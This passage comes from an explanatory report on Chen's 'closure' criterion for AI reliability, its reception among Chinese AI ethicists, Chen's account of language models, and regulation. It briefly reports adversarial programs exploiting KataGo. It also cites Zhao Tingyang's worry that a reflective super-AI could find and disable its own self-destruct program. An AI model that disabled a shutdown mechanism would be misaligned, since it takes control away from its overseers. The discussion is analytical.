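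Nobody established that about Lee's move, but Go programs do have such weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find them in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. Although Go has exact rules, a definite winner and unlimited practice data, KataGo's millions of games did not represent every position an opponent could set up. A home has none of those advantages. Tests there can reveal that the data are not representative, as a single missed fall would, but can never prove that they are.

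## Reception in China and the test of general-purpose AI

Chen's ideas have spread in China mostly through his posts and through teaching. Hou's survey of work from July 2017 to January 2021 presents him as a leading institutional voice and introduces him before any of the philosophers. Hou expects Chen's committee to become an important research centre but could not yet confirm any results from it. The survey covers Chen's mission for AI ethics but not closure, and none of the other writers in it takes up his three levels. This is only weak evidence that others ignored the proposal, because Hou selected notable topics and did not attempt a full count.

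Teachers have used Chen's 2021 textbook in courses on AI ethics. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also cites it. The article is about international "soft law" (norms that states and companies accept although no court enforces them). It cites the book as a whole, so the citation doesn't show which of Chen's arguments the authors found useful.

Chen's committee has also given him a platform. Its June 2021 forum with the Berggruen centre at Peking University, the third in an annual series, brought together engineers, lawyers and philosophers. One participant, Zhu Jing of Xiamen University, argued that the public anthropomorphises AI too much, perhaps for some of the same reasons that people take to religion and conspiracy theories. According to the Berggruen Institute's report, Chen's own talk covered neutral research and Gong-Yi innovation but not closure.

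Lu and Cui (2022), in *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China*, still found that Chinese research was unsystematic and had a gap between theory and practice. They called for an AI ethics system "with Chinese characteristics". Their criticism suggests that few researchers were working within Chen's structure by then.

Feminist criticism of Chen has concerned his robots. After he called for ethical guidelines in January 2019, one critic objected that he had forgotten something decisive, and pointed to the female-looking "Robot Goddess" Jia Jia. His engineers specified how Jia Jia should talk and move. In Chen's terms, the design was ethically open if they didn't consider what people learn from a machine that looks like a beautiful young woman and does as it is told. The national principles already include fairness, but somebody would have to turn it into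 a code on how robots look.

### Chen among the philosophers

Of the positions in Hou's survey, Du Yanyong's is probably the closest to Chen's. Du argued in 2016 that AI will bring unforeseeable risks even if machines never surpass people. He wanted designers to build ethics into products and, unlike Chen, also wanted to cap AI's intelligence. Chen's closure criterion doesn't justify a cap, because the same method can be dependable on a Go board but not in a kitchen. But Chen's approach works best when somebody knows where the machine will be used. The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways customers will use it, so a limit on the model itself, as Du proposed, may be easier to apply.

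Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct program is meant for later, when a super-AI is already running and threatens humanity's place in the world. Chen's check comes before deployment, so it offers no help if its result was wrong. But a machine able to reflect on its whole system, the kind Zhao fears, might find and disable the self-destruct program. The two also disagree about work. Chen thought much factory labour went against human nature, while Zhao feared people with nothing left to do would find life meaningless.

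JeeLoo Liu based her rules for robots on three virtues in the *Analects*: loyalty, reciprocity and humanity. She tested the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under her rules, a robot that drives the trolley diverts it, because that is its job, and a robot with any other role does nothing. Liu assumes that the robot already has the correct number of people on each track. In practice, an engineer has to build a system that gets this information from a camera, perhaps in the rain, and Chen's criterion is about whether anyone can rely on the result.

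Wu Tongli's objection to Liu is close to Chen's thinking. Wu called Liu's position a kind of "idealised rule-following", which assumes that people can write rules for every moral situation and that a robot will avoid moral danger if it obeys them strictly. In Chen's terms, Liu treats morality as a closed scenario. But Wu concluded that an AI able to judge situations and adjust its rules should count as a moral subject, whereas Chen leaves responsibility with people.

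Duan Weiwen divides that responsibility more exactly. He calls present AI a "pseudo-subject" because it only imitates the functions of a mind, and he distinguishes the people who control a system from those who design it and those who use it. If the fall robot misses a fall, this distinction would help determine what the manufacturer owes and what the family owes after cancelling the neighbour's calls.

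Chen also draws on classical texts, but he uses them to say what society should want from innovation, while Liu uses them to write the robot's instructions. An engineer's approach can reduce ethical problems to technical ones, a criticism that Hou says Yang Qingfeng made of the 2019 declaration by young computer scientists in Shanghai. A company that treated closure as the whole of ethics would make the same mistake, and Chen's mission and principles are there partly to prevent that.

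### The government's ethics review

In April 2026 the Chinese government issued the final trial version of its measures for AI ethics review. Like Chen's bottom level, the measures impose duties on organisations, but they mainly establish a procedure. To know what to look for, a review committee would still need the kind of code Chen wants.

The measures also cover research and development, which Chen wanted regulators to treat separately from products. A committee that reviews a project in the laboratory can stop a bad design early, but it may have to judge an algorithm before anyone knows what it is for.

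China's general rules on science ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a second review by outside experts for some kinds of work, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health. Like Chen's criterion, this requirement depends on the setting, but it is based on the harm a failure could cause rather than on whether designers can specify the setting in advance. It is therefore closer to his condition that errors must not be fatal than to closure itself. The similarity does not show that officials drew on Chen's work, since many people were calling for binding rules.

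### Chen on large language models

ChatGPT appeared after Chen had formulated his closure criterion, and it seemed to do what the criterion ruled out. People asked it about anything, although no fixed standard covers every conversation. Chen responded with a formal theory of language models, published in 智能系统学报 in 2023, and restated it in his 2024 paper on manufacturing.

The theory turns his account of word associations into axioms. One of them implies, for example, that a context is at least as strongly associated with "speaker" as with "browser" if every word in it is. Chen considers the theory a scientific explanation of a model's basic training and of its response to prompts. He admits that it leaves out fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to what people want. This is a large omission because developers have since made much of their progress in reasoning through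 further training after the basic stage.

Chen supports the theory with tests that other researchers ran. In one, a child has 21 yuan, gets 15 more and wants to buy toys at 6 yuan each. ChatGPT answered that the child could buy five, then explained correctly that 36 divided by 6 is six. In another, GPT-4 had to find subsets of a list of numbers that add up to 37. Every number was even, so no such subset exists, but GPT-4 offered answers anyway. Chen interprets the first case as a failure to use what one knows and the second as a failure to recognise what one doesn't know. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried the puzzle of the farmer with two chickens in June 2024, a model wrongly replied that the farmer needed at least five crossings.

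Chen disagreed with some researchers who expected larger models and more training to remove such errors. He argued that natural language is not closed and that no amount of text can represent everything people might say, so more data alone could not give a model logical ability. He considered a program logically reliable for a task only if its operations in that task were always correct. People also fail this test, but Chen argued that a model is a machine and that the standards of computer science apply to it.

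The philosopher Zhang Liying, in *大语言模型推理机制探索*, also describes language models as predicting associations between words and treats pattern matching as central to their "reasoning". This similarity doesn't show that Zhang borrowed from Chen. Zhang still counts what the models do as a kind of reasoning and hopes to improve it by adding rules of logic and outside standards for judging inferences. Chen, by contrast, thinks association and logic differ in kind, and he assigns reasoning to a separate program.

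His plan for doing this in industry has seven steps:

1. Engineers choose a fairly independent part of an industry and create a language in which every statement about it has an exact meaning. They may also have to change the machines and the production process.
2. They rewrite what is known about that part in the new language, so that a program can decide whether given conditions guarantee a given goal.
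3. They train a language model to translate users' requests into this language.
4. They build a reasoning engine from brute-force methods.
5. They verify the engine's logic, with the help of automatic proof tools.
6. They check its conclusions against data from the real workplace.
7. When someone uses the system, an engineer confirms that the translation matches what the user meant, and only then runs the engine.

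Suppose a worker asks whether a press can handle "the thinner steel". The model translates this as 0.8 mm, the engineer approves it, and the engine correctly proves that a 0.8 mm sheet won't crack. If the worker meant 0.7 mm, the proof is about the wrong sheet. Chen acknowledges that both people and models can make such mistakes, so his guarantee begins only after the translation.

He presents AlphaGo Zero as the first success of this approach. In the classical theory of planning, the value Q of making move a in position s is

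Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next position s′, and γ sets how much the future counts. T is the probability of reaching s′, which in Go depends on the opponent. Since nobody can fully know the opponent, Chen considers Go open in this form, even though its rules are complete. AlphaGo Zero used an average instead:

Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

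To evaluate a move, the program runs N simulations that begin with it and averages its estimates of the positions they reach. According to Chen, this average doesn't depend on the opponent, so the change made Go closed. This claim is too strong. The simulated replies come from the program's own network, so the average assumes an opponent who plays somewhat like the program. KataGo lost to a program that played in a completely different way.

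### Closure and general-purpose AI

Closure has held up poorly as a limit on what AI can do. The title of Chen's first paper on closure refers to the "boundaries of ability" of existing AI, but by 2026 people were using general-purpose models for work that no fixed data set or standard covers. Chen could reply that people often use tools they can't fully rely on, and that his criterion concerns reliance. His own examples come from models of 2023 and 2024, and the comparison with later systems is this report's.

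The closure criterion is more useful as a guide to reliability. Chen cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model used an outside reasoning program to check its answers. The combination was right 99.6 per cent of the time on one fairly simple set of problems, but only about 80 per cent on several others. Success depended heavily on the task, as Chen would expect, although newer models would probably do better.

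A model with a high score can still be unreliable. For instance, a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, independent of the other tries, would get five in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵).

Factory settings are much easier to close, but Chen writes that industrial users often require 99.9 per cent accuracy or more. On a line that handles 1,000 parts a shift, a robot that packs 96 per cent of them correctly would fail 40 times, while one with 99.9 per cent accuracy would fail once. Because a network can fall short of the required standard even in a closed setting, Chen made meeting that standard a separate condition.

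Self-driving cars are harder for Chen to accommodate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Public roads are open, and a crash can kill, so they fail both closure and strong closure. A regulator who had required strong closure for a licence would have kept these cars off the road, and if Waymo's finding is right, more people would have been hurt. Still, an engineer could use Chen's criterion to identify what might cause failures, such as building work that changes a road overnight. The company could then narrow the task, for example by keeping its cars off those roads.

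In an October 2026 interview with Caixin, Gong Ke, a well-known Chinese scientist, said that people should not hold AI back by demanding absolute safety. He also wanted engineers to build ethical rules into their designs. His view fits the Waymo case better than a strict reading of strong closure does.

The computer scientist Li Guojie (2026), in *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, puts the boundary in a different place. He argues that nearly all AI research remains within computation and that talk of "machine values" is a mistake. He worries instead about "unconscious intelligence" that keeps changing the real world without a "kill switch". Such a switch matters once a machine is at work, after Chen's criterion has helped people decide where to use it. A company that sells a general-purpose agent can't list everywhere customers will use it, so it will need the switch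 even if it has checked every scenario it could think of.
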